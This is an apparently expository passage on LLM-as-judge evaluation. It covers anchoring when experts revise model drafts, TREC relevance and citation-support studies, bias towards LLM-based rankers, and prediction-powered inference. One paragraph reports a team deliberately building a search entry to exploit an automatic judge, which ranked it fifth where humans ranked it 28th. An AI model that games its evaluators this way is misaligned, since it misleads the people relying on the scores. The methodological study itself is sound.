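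*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by covert AI agents, used a language model to label cognitive biases in the agents' comments. Two annotators marked which of the model's labels were wrong. The researchers flipped those labels, treated the result as each annotator's own labels, and calculated the model's kappa against them. The annotators did disagree with the model in one category, where they saw bias in emotional language that the model had not labeled as biased. But a kappa calculated this way mostly measures how often people objected to the model's labels, and they might have chosen other labels if they had not seen the model's first.

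### Policy experts with and without suggestions

Experts might be harder to sway than crowdworkers, who have little at stake and often know little about the subject. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter et al., 2024) tested four international policy specialists on transcripts of long interviews about AI policy in India.

In the first stage, four experts worked out which topics the interviews covered. Two started from a list of 22 topics drawn up by GPT-4, and two started without one. The pair with the list mostly merged or removed its topics and ended with 12. The unaided pair found 27. All four then discussed both lists and settled on 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five was "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts defended firmly even though it came up in only a small part of the interviews. Riley and colleagues' translators marked many errors that the programs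 had missed, but the two experts who started from GPT-4's list added few topics. The translators knew what kinds of error to look for, whereas the experts were still deciding what the categories should be and may have taken them from the draft.

In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's labels showing and one without. Their agreement with GPT-4 averaged a kappa of 0.44 without the labels and 0.72 with them, though it varied widely between experts.

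| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided | Kappa with GPT-4, labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| A2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| A3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| A4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

A3's agreement with the model barely changed, while A4's nearly tripled. Each expert's two figures come from different transcripts, so some of the change may reflect how hard each transcript was. The same pattern holds between the two experts who labelled the same transcript, but that comparison is between different people. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about one in a hundred trillion, which treats 176 paragraphs as independent evidence. With four experts and four transcripts, the uncertainty is much greater. All four experts moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than the p-value.

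Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with draft labels. Three of them averaged 225 words a minute with the labels and 96 without. The researchers left out A4's times because of interruptions. A3 was nearly four times as fast with the labels but agreed with the model hardly more than before, so a reviewer can apparently gain speed without giving up independent judgement. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one expert on two transcripts.

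The same circularity appears here, because GPT-4 was scored against labels that experts had made by revising its own. Its precision was 44% against the experts' unaided labels and 71% against the revised ones, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%. Choi and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 was simply right and the experts had recognised it. They rejected this explanation because the unaided experts had agreed with the model so much less, and concluded that its suggestions had anchored the experts. The study does show that GPT-4's labels changed the experts' judgements, but it cannot show whether the judgements got worse, because no paragraph had an independent answer to compare them with.

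### Earlier evidence from grammar

Linguists met the same problem with pre-annotation, in which people label sentences by correcting the output of a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. They often test parsers on sentences labelled this way. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured how this affects the test. Five students with months of practice in the task worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student marked the structure from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students reviewed the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the draft.

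This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words that each parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human draft, then reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's draft, then reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's draft, then reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored the same on the human key. Each scored about four points higher than the other on a key made from its own draft. Each also scored two to three points higher on the other parser's key than on the human one, because the parsers' outputs shared some patterns that the reviewers had left unchanged.

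Berzak and colleagues also tested quality, which neither Schroeder's team nor Choi's could do. For each sentence, the fifth student, who had not worked on it and did not know where each label came from, ranked the labels wherever the keys differed. These judges preferred the human key's label 57% to 64% of the time, depending on the parser and the kind of label. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases when the reviewer had approved a label that only one parser gave, but in only 52% to 58% when both parsers had given the same label. Some of the movement towards the parsers had therefore introduced errors, and some had replaced one acceptable reading with another.

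The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because two students had worked on each sentence in the human key and only one on each sentence in the parser keys. An older result suggests that this difference matters. The Penn Treebank project, which built a widely used collection of labelled English text, reported in 1993 that people who labelled words from scratch took twice as long as people who corrected a program's labels, and had an error rate about 50% higher. One person correcting a draft may well be more accurate than one person working without a draft, but still less accurate than two people working without one.

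The effect also depends on the draft's quality and the reviewer's skill. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010), two annotators marked parts of speech in 50 sentences from scratch and later corrected a program's labels for the same sentences. The program was 96.4% accurate on half the sentences, and a weaker version was 81.6% accurate on the other half. The less skilled annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with the good draft and from 94.6% to 95.2% with the poor one. The more skilled annotator stayed at about 98% with the good draft but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the poor one, a difference of about a dozen words. These mistakes were so obvious that the researchers attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without a draft, but had also felt more likely to overlook things. *Quality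 and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) later found that drafts from a highly accurate parser made annotators faster and more consistent with no loss of quality.

### Could the reviewers have moved towards the truth?

Schroeder and colleagues concede that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence and that specialists might resist. Results from Choi's experts and Berzak's trained students suggest that expertise is not enough to prevent this influence. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Two pathologists corrected a model's drafts while extracting facts such as tumour type and grade from 893 surgical reports. As a check, 196 of the reports were also labelled without drafts. Kappa differed between the two conditions by 0.015 on average, with a median difference of zero. The pathologists may have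 recognised reports they had already labelled, which could have hidden a small effect. But a pathology report usually states the tumour's grade, whereas people talking about vaccines don't state which theme they are illustrating. The room a task leaves for interpretation probably matters more than the reviewer's profession, although these studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

By that reasoning, a draft could sway experts who rate bias in medical trials. Hevia and colleagues, who built the ROBOTO2 tool for such ratings, acknowledge that its drafts may have influenced the answers their experts kept, and they leave measuring any influence to later work.

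A stronger objection is that the unaided labels are poor. Before the main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues found only low to medium agreement among crowdworkers on these themes. Someone considering 20 themes for every excerpt can easily miss a passing mention of evidence, so 19 may be closer to the truth about "Basing decisions on data" than 4. Models do catch things that people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a remark reveals about its speaker, annotators didn't notice that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, but the model did. Annotators in that project see the model's labels only after making their own first judgement, and the paper cites both Choi and Schroeder as the reason.

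The objection may be right, but the experiment supports it no more than it supports the opposite view. The figures would look the same if GPT-4 applied the theme too loosely and the crowd went along with it. To find out which happened, someone who knew the themes well would have to read the fifteen or so excerpts on which the two groups differed without knowing which group gave which answer, as Berzak's judges did. Even that would not settle cases where readers legitimately see different things in a text, as they often do with hate speech. In those cases a researcher may want to record the range of readings, and a shared draft narrows it.

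The lower F1 score of 0.47 measures how closely GPT-4's labels match those of people who haven't seen them. A hospital considering replacing its physicians with an LLM judge needs to know this. It can't learn it from the 0.79, which depends partly on how willing people were to accept GPT-4's suggestions. Neither score measures GPT-4's accuracy, because there is no independent truth to compare its labels with.

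A biased answer key can distort a ranking of systems even when its labels are good. Berzak's two parsers were equally accurate on the human key, but either one would have won a contest by about four points if the organisers had used it to draft the contest's answer key.

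## The case that revision adds too little to be worth paying for

Researchers who hold the third view think evaluators often gain little from paying reviewers. Someone who wants to know which of several systems is best needs only their ranking, and the model's unrevised scores may already rank them correctly.

Many scoring errors don't change how systems rank. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three chatbots, and the language model scores every answer half a point too high. All three averages rise by half a point, so the best chatbot still comes first. Random errors also do little harm, since they mostly cancel in each average. If physicians correct these errors, the individual scores become more accurate, but the hospital buys the same chatbot. Only an error that helps one chatbot more than another can change the choice. The argument doesn't extend to a hospital that has one chatbot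 and wants to know how often it gives dangerous advice, because scoring every answer too high could distort that estimate.

### How TREC ranks search systems

The main evidence comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes the process. NIST gives research groups a collection of documents and a set of topics, each describing something a person wants to find out. The groups submit runs, each of which is one system's ranked results for all the topics. The collection is too large to judge in full, so NIST merges the top results from many runs into a pool for each topic. Its assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, judge only the pool, and documents outside it count as not relevant.

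Assessors disagree about relevance, and the same assessor may judge a document differently on another day. TREC can tolerate these differences because comparisons between systems stay stable when the judgments change, as Soboroff and Awad point out. If replacing one assessor with another hardly affects the ranking of systems, replacing the assessor with a model might not affect it much either. The saving would be considerable, since Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Auto-Judge* that a large exercise like TREC costs tens of thousands of dollars.

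Researchers usually compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D, and a model ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and differ only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.90 means that the rankings order 5% of the pairs differently.

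### Relevance judgments in 2024

In 2024 TREC had a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and then writes an answer that cites them. Shivani Upadhyay and the track's other organisers used 77 runs from its search task to compare four ways of judging relevance. In the first, Umbrela labelled the passages by itself, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the second, assessors judged them from scratch. In the third, called filtering, assessors saw only the passages that Umbrela had not rejected, without its labels. In the fourth, called revision, they saw a similarly filtered pool along with Umbrela's label for each passage.

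The organisers then compared the ranking from people's labels with the ranking from Umbrela's labels on the same topics.

| Tau with Umbrela's ranking | Labels from scratch | Revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Systems ranked by their average over all topics | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Systems ranked within each topic, then averaged | 0.553 | 0.718 |

The organisers concluded from the top row that a model could replace assessors in this kind of evaluation. They wrote that the cost of keeping people involved did "not bring obvious tangible benefits". Clarke and Dietz (2024) quote and reject this conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*.

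Revision brought people much closer to the model within topics but no closer overall. An invented example with two systems, X and Y, shows how this can happen.

| Scores for X / Y | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Model's labels | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.5 |

People and the model disagree about which system is better on topic 1, but X has the higher average under both sets of labels. If people saw the model's labels and accepted them on topic 1, they would agree with the model on all three topics instead of two. Agreement on the averages couldn't rise because it was already complete. For the real rankings, agreement was already almost complete before any revision.

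The 0.867 figure is the most direct evidence of what revision changed, because it compares the ranking before and after revision. The two rankings differ on roughly 195 of the 2,926 pairs among 77 runs, or about 7%. This is a small share, but slightly more than when the model's ranking was compared with that of people working from scratch. Nobody can tell whether those 195 changes improved the ranking, because each condition used different topics and no topic had both revised labels and labels made from scratch. The different topics could also account for the gap between 0.890 and 0.867, and for some of the rise within topics.

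The study also had no human baseline. If a second group of assessors had judged the same topics from scratch, the organisers could have calculated tau between the two human rankings. A tau of 0.89 would have meant that the model was as good as another assessor for this purpose, while 0.96 would have meant that using the model roughly tripled the number of disagreements.

### Passages that no reviewer saw

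The revision was also incomplete. According to NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page, the filtering and revision conditions both left out every passage that Umbrela had given its lowest label. Reviewers could lower a label that was too high, but they could not restore a relevant passage that Umbrela had given the lowest label.

Suppose someone searches for the risks of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. A useful passage might discuss anti-inflammatory drugs and blood thinners without naming either medicine. If the model labels that passage irrelevant, it counts as irrelevant in both the revised ranking and the model's own. The mistake makes the two rankings look more alike, and a system that finds the passage gets no credit in either.

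TREC's own pools have always missed some relevant documents, so the omission need not be serious. Soboroff and Awad describe tests on two early collections. Removing the relevant documents that only one run had found changed that run's score by an average of 0.5% in one collection and 2.2% in the other. The missing documents were spread evenly across runs, which kept the comparison fair. In a later collection, though, one type of document filled the pools, and the judgments were biased against runs that retrieved other types. A model that repeatedly fails to recognise the same kind of passage could cause a similar bias. Organisers can check for it cheaply by having people judge a random sample of the rejected passages, as Kikuta did with rejected user requests.

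### Do the citations support the answer?

The same track also tested revision on a task closer to checking a chatbot. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) studied answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. Assessors read each sentence with the first passage it cited and decided whether the passage gave it full, partial or no support. They worked from scratch on 22 topics (6,742 sentence–passage pairs) and saw GPT-4o's label first on the other 14 (4,165 pairs).

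The assessors gave exactly the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of pairs when they labelled from scratch and in 72% when they revised its labels. Tau between the human and model rankings of the submissions was at least 0.79 in both conditions. As with relevance, GPT-4o ranked the submissions much as people did, though it agreed with them far less on individual labels.

Thakur and colleagues then sampled about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. On the topics without drafts, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. On the topics with drafts, the figures were 52% and 37%.

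The second pair of figures supports the third view more strongly. On a topic with drafts, any disagreement means a reviewer saw GPT-4o's label and changed it. If the independent person was right, reviewers changed correct labels to wrong ones more often than the reverse, so the organisers would have paid for revision and got slightly worse labels.

However, one person's opinion is limited evidence. The independent person gave "full support" to half of the 537 pairs, while the original assessors gave "no support" to 47% of them, so the disagreement may have been partly about how strict to be. The sample also contains no cases in which a reviewer accepted GPT-4o's label, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's errors reviewers missed. A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

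Some of the assessors' errors were clear. One assessor chose "no support" for an answer stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages as 19. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different errors: it sometimes missed the end of a sentence, and it gave "partial support" to passages that were on the right subject but contained none of the claimed facts.

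That second habit is lenient, and the number of "no support" labels roughly shows how much reviewers corrected it.

| Condition | "No support" from people | "No support" from GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 22 topics | 34.7% | 18.0% | 16.7 points |
| Revised, 14 topics | 30.7% | 19.0% | 11.7 points |

Reviewers clearly made GPT-4o's labels stricter, but the table doesn't show whether the drafts also made reviewers more lenient. The gap between people and GPT-4o is five points smaller with revision, but the two rows cover different topics. GPT-4o was more lenient than people on some topics and stricter on others, so a few unusual topics among the 14 could have narrowed the gap. Assessors working from scratch on those 14 topics might also have differed from GPT-4o by 12 points, in which case the drafts had no effect on strictness. To find out, the organisers would have needed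 both revised and from-scratch labels for the same pairs.

### When the ranking is right but the scores are wrong

Other TREC data confirm that a model can rank systems well with labels that often differ from people's. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), Meng, Mo and colleagues compared Umbrela's labels with assessors' labels on five years of an earlier search track. The two sets of labels produced similar rankings of systems, with a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 on one common measure, but kappa for the individual labels was only 0.42 to 0.50. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that small classifiers built for single topics matched people's labels much better than prompted language models did, but were only moderately better at reproducing the ranking of systems.

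This matters to anyone who reuses the labels, for example to train a search engine or find the answers that need fixing, but not to someone who only wants the ranking. The hospital might choose the right chatbot from its judge's scores and still not know that the chatbot gives bad advice about warfarin.

Even the ranking depends on how researchers turn labels into a score. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search over Brazilian Portuguese documents, found that a model's labels were too generous. The labels still ranked systems adequately on two measures that give more credit for relevant results near the top, but not on measures that count how many of the first ten results are relevant or how many of the relevant documents appear among those ten. The choice of model also matters. According to *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), DeepSeek V3 did about as well as GPT-4o in the same tool,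 Llama 3.3 did slightly worse, and smaller models did worse still.

A high tau can also hide disagreement at the top of the ranking. Very weak systems are easy to tell from good ones, and every such pair raises tau. When Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the 2024 search task using only the 20 systems that people rated highest, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51. People and the model disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs among those 20. The model ranked people's top system sixth, and people ranked the model's top system fifth. Some of this is probably noise, because good systems have similar scores and assessors had judged only 27 topics from scratch. Two groups of people might also have disagreed about the top 20. Still, researchers usually want to show that a new method beats the best existing one, and a tau of 0.89 across all systems is weak evidence that the model can judge that comparison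 correctly.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, avoided much of the noise by building six artificial rankings. One ordered passages exactly by their human labels, and the other five were copies of it with a few good and bad results swapped. The difference between any two of the six was statistically significant under the human labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels put one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on one year's topics and three on another year's.

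### Bias towards systems that use language models

The third view depends on the model's errors affecting all systems alike. That is doubtful when some of the systems also use language models, because the search system and the judge both predict how relevant a passage is. If their predictions are similar, the system will rank the passages the judge scores highest at the top and score well, even where people would disagree with both.

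Balog and colleagues tested this with search results that various programs had reordered. The scores below are for the 2019 topics, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| How the results were ordered | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| By the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same, with the first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| By Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
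| By RankT5, a smaller language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| By keyword matching (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Both artificial orderings scored higher than the two language models when people did the labelling, and lower when Gemini 1.5 Pro did it. Balog and colleagues call this result the first empirical evidence of a significant bias towards rankers that use language models.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers built the artificial orderings from the same human labels that appear in the first column, so they were bound to do well there. A fairer test would have scored them with a second assessor's labels. Keyword matching is a better comparison because it uses no language model. It gained 0.21 from the switch to Gemini's labels, while the two language models gained 0.20 and 0.19. The language models had less room to rise, so some bias may remain, but most of the gain looks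 like general leniency. In a separate test, Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages and found no sign that Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the rewritten text.

The evidence of bias is stronger when the system and the judge are closely related. Meng and colleagues used eight reordering programs as judges and had each one score all eight. The judges rated their own program highest, followed by others from the same family. These were mostly small or older models, but a University of Waterloo team got a similar result with GPT-4o. The team built a 2024 entry to exploit automatic judging by having GPT-4o label the passages from 15 preliminary runs and then compare the best ones in pairs. The entry ranked fifth using Umbrela's labels but 28th using human labels.

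Developers could produce the same effect without trying to cheat, because a model that is good at judging search results is also good at finding them. In the experiment that reordered the 2024 systems' results using Umbrela's labels, tau among the top five systems fell to −0.40, which means that the judge and people ranked seven of the ten pairs of systems in opposite order.

These results are a strong reason not to rely on the model's scores alone, but they don't show that having experts revise those scores solves the problem. If a reviewer accepts an inflated draft score, the final score is inflated too. The 2024 study couldn't test whether reviewers would catch such inflation, because few of the systems had used a judge's methods to order their results. Clarke and Dietz want human judgments as the standard, which fits better with experts scoring separately than with experts revising drafts.

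### TREC after 2024

The organisers stopped using revised scores the following year. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which people and models separately judged relevance and citation support. At an earlier stage, people still edited two kinds of model draft, the subtopics of each topic and the lists of facts that a good answer should contain. Assessors could rewrite a fact, split it or change its importance. Correcting a list may be a better use of an assessor's time than correcting a single score, because it affects the score of every answer on the topic.

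The results give limited support to that idea. The organisers' standard was a procedure in which assessors edited the facts and decided which answers contained them. When measuring the share of essential facts that an answer covered, a fully automatic procedure came least close to this standard, and one in which people edited the facts and a model did only the matching came closest. But the latter used the same edited facts as the standard, so its results would be closer even if the editing had not improved anything. On another measure, the share of subtopics covered, the ranking of systems was closer to the standard when a model wrote the facts and nobody edited them.

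The separate scores again agreed well on rankings and poorly on labels. Research groups and the organisers submitted 36 sets of relevance labels on a five-point scale. The best set, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, matched the assessors' labels 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. How bad that is depends on how often two assessors would agree on the same scale. Still, combining the labels of several models produced a ranking of the search systems similar to the one based on human labels.

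GPT-OSS 120B also judged citation support, and it was more lenient than the assessors by an amount that varied between systems. One system's support score was 0.41 with the assessors' labels and 0.68 with the model's, which lifted it from 28th place to 16th. The top system's score rose only from 0.84 to 0.95, and it stayed first. Subtracting the same amount from every system's score would not have moved the 16th-place system back to 28th.

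TREC has since made testing judges a separate task. Farzi and colleagues created a benchmark that compares automatic judges with human assessments on both individual labels and rankings, with separate figures for the best systems. Judges must produce their scores before the human labels are public, so a model can't have learned the labels in training. TREC Auto-Judge, the 2026 track built on this benchmark, accepted entries until October 14, including manual and semi-automatic ones. A team could therefore enter revised scores and have them compared with human labels for the same answers, a comparison that neither of the 2024 studies could make.

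## The case for keeping human and model scores separate

A human score measures a model's full error only if the person gave it without knowing the model's score. When the physician lowers the ibuprofen answer's score from 4 to 2, the hospital learns that its judge scored the answer two points too high. If the model's draft had influenced the physician to settle on 3, the hospital would have measured an error of only one point and had no way to detect the other point.

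Researchers who hold the fourth view therefore want people and models to work separately, with their results combined afterwards. This prevents circular evaluation, because the model judge's labels can't influence the human labels used to test it. Depending on the proposal, people would score a random sample blind, list what a good answer should contain, or score each item before seeing the model's score.

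### Correcting the model's average with blind scores

Suppose the judge passes or fails 10,000 chatbot answers, and the hospital wants to know what share of them its physicians would pass. For any set of answers,

average human score = average model score + average of (human score − model score)

The hospital knows the first term on the right, because the judge has scored everything. Physicians can estimate the second term by scoring a random sample blind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built a general method on this idea, which survey statisticians already used under the name "difference estimator". For an average, the estimate is

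θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f is the model's score, y is the human score, N is the number of answers that only the model scored, and n is the number that both scored. If the judge passes too many answers, the first average is too high, but the differences in the second are negative by the same amount on average, so the error cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the precision:

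standard error = √(variance of f / N + variance of (y − f) / n)

When N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part. A judge that scores every answer exactly half a point too high does no harm, because a few blind scores reveal the constant difference. But errors that vary from one answer to the next make the estimate less precise.

In the hospital, the judge passes 72% of the 10,000 answers. Physicians score 400 other randomly chosen answers blind, and the human-minus-model difference averages −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.35. This would happen, for example, if the physicians failed 37 answers that the judge passed and passed 13 that it failed. The corrected pass rate is 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66, with a standard error of √(0.35²/400 + 0.72 × 0.28/10,000), or about 0.018. The 400 human scores alone would give a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34/400), or about 0.024. Without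 the judge, the hospital would need about 690 human scores to bring the standard error down to 0.018.

If the physicians had revised the judge's drafts for those 400 answers and left 60% of its net error in place, the measured difference would have been −0.024 and the estimate 0.696. The standard error would also have been smaller, because the more drafts people accept, the less often their scores differ from the judge's. The last row of the table assumes that errors in both directions remained equally often.

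| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores only | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| 400 blind scores only | 0.66 | 0.024 |
| Judge's scores corrected with 400 blind scores | 0.66 | 0.018 |
| Judge's scores corrected with 400 revised drafts | 0.696 | 0.012 |

Using the revised drafts would make the hospital more confident in a less accurate estimate. The drafts give a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.72, which excludes the 0.66 that the physicians would have found by themselves.

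The guarantee holds only if the blindly scored answers represent the answers the hospital wants to know about, so physicians can't just pick the ones that look interesting. The judge must also be independent of the sample. If the hospital rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches those 400 scores, the judge will look more accurate on that sample than it is on other answers, and the hospital will need a fresh sample.

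### How many human scores a judge can save

The plain method can do worse than human scores alone if the judge's errors are so erratic that the differences vary more than the human scores do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge's scores according to how well they predict the human ones, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In the hospital example, the best weight is about 0.72, and using it would make the 400 blind scores as informative as roughly 780.

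Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can use model scores to increase the effective size of a random human sample by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and model scores. This limit holds however many scores the judge model produces. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right, so the judge can then at best halve the number of human scores an evaluator needs.

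The saving is often much smaller, even when agreement is high. In the example at the start of this reference, a judge and a person both accept nearly everything and agree on 93 cases out of 100. The correlation is only 0.33, so 400 blind scores would be worth at most about 450. The judge agrees with the person so often because most answers are good, and it is little help in finding the few bad ones.

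Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail judgments, the gain in effective sample size stayed below a factor of two except when the best models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Earlier applications of the method had rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict increased the gain a little, to just over two when the judge was slightly better than the model it judged.

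The halving limit assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at answering, and newer models may not fit that assumption. Checking an answer can be much easier than writing one, especially with a good rubric or a reference answer. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of human scores needed by up to three quarters. The hospital's judge agrees with physicians on about 87% of answers, while the chatbot passes only 66%, so the limit doesn't apply there. Even so, the best possible gain is only about a factor of two.

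Later work tries to get more from the human scores or to relax the conditions. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, and GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of them. It trained a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 and people would agree, to pick out the comparisons on which the model's labels are useful.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, presented a method for ranking models on public leaderboards, which often use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models to compare. These rankings can be very uncertain. In October 2026, the data on one mathematics leaderboard were consistent with its top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th. The method gives more weight to votes on pairs that the platform was unlikely to choose, so that frequently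 chosen pairs don't dominate. It cut costs by up to 53% in tests on synthetic data. Sargent and colleagues also proved that the platform must keep choosing some comparisons at random unless the judge is perfect.

### Reusing blind scores for another model

A hospital that has paid for 400 blind scores of one chatbot's answers will want to reuse them for the next chatbot. An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, seems to allow this. It requires only the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails).

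true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hospital's judge passes 95% of good answers and fails 73% of bad ones. Suppose a second chatbot has the same true pass rate as the first, 66%, but writes more persuasively, so the judge fails only 60% of its bad answers. The judge will then pass 76% of its answers overall. If the hospital corrects that figure with the error rates from the first chatbot, it will get about 72% and wrongly conclude that the new chatbot is six points better.

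Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' scores with one set of judge error rates can reverse their ranking. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between the two models' answers. On biology questions from a harder version of MMLU, one judge had a J of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that used the same error rates for both ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

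Prediction-powered estimates avoided this problem in Fiedler's simulations when each model had its own human scores. In the 2025 TREC results, the judge was more lenient towards some systems than others, which suggests that the problem also arises outside simulations. A hospital comparing five chatbots should therefore plan for five blind samples, one for each chatbot, at least until it knows that its judge treats all five alike. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a variant that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output.

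### Finding out what the judge is biased towards

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without explaining what went wrong. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a way to look for the causes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and use regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. With two graders and two chatbots, the simplest useful version is

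score level = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × chatbot + β₃ × (grader × chatbot)

The formula gives a position on a continuous scale, and estimated cut-off points divide that scale into the scores 1 to 10. This avoids assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 9 to 10. β₁ measures whether the judge is more lenient than the person, and β₂ whether one chatbot is better. β₃ measures whether the judge favours one chatbot more than the person does, an error that can lead a hospital to buy the wrong chatbot.

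An analyst can add answer length to the regression to see whether the judge rewards long answers, or add individual questions to see which ones the graders disagree on. A kappa of 0.5 could come from random errors or from consistent disagreement about one type of question, and the analyst can use the regression to distinguish the two. The regression also gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which matters when the hospital has only a few hundred scores.

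Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data, so their examples show how to use it but not how well it works on real judges. The method finds only the biases the analyst thinks to include. It also needs human scores that the judge hasn't influenced, because anchoring would shrink β₁ and β₃ and make a biased judge look fair.

Without human scores, an analyst can mistake good judgment for bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried removing a judge's preference for length. This helped on a test set built so that length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of news summaries rated by people, longer summaries tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.79), and the adjustment made the judge worse at finding the best ones.

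### Experts supply the facts and the model looks for them

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz, who co-wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, objects to blind scoring almost as strongly as to revising drafts. People are bad at reducing a long answer and a complicated rubric to one number, and blind scorers get no help with it. Two experts read the rubric differently or overlook different things, and their criteria shift as they see more answers, so the resulting scores contain errors that don't average out.

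Dietz would have experts decide which information matters for each request, and then have the model check which answers contain it. For the ibuprofen question, a physician might write that a good answer warns of bleeding with warfarin, tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and suggests a safer painkiller. The model then looks for those three points in a thousand answers. The physician's judgment affects every score without being influenced by a draft score. Checking whether an answer contains a stated fact is also a narrower task than judging its accuracy, so the model's own standards have less effect on the scores.

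Evaluators have used such lists for more than two decades, but there is little evidence that they solve this problem, since the 2025 TREC result in their favour came from a standard that used the same edited facts. The lists are also better at catching omissions than false statements. If the chatbot mentions all three points and then recommends a dangerous dose, it gets full marks unless the physician foresaw the mistake. Shifting criteria remain a problem too, because an expert who writes the list before reading any answers will miss things that only the answers would bring to mind.

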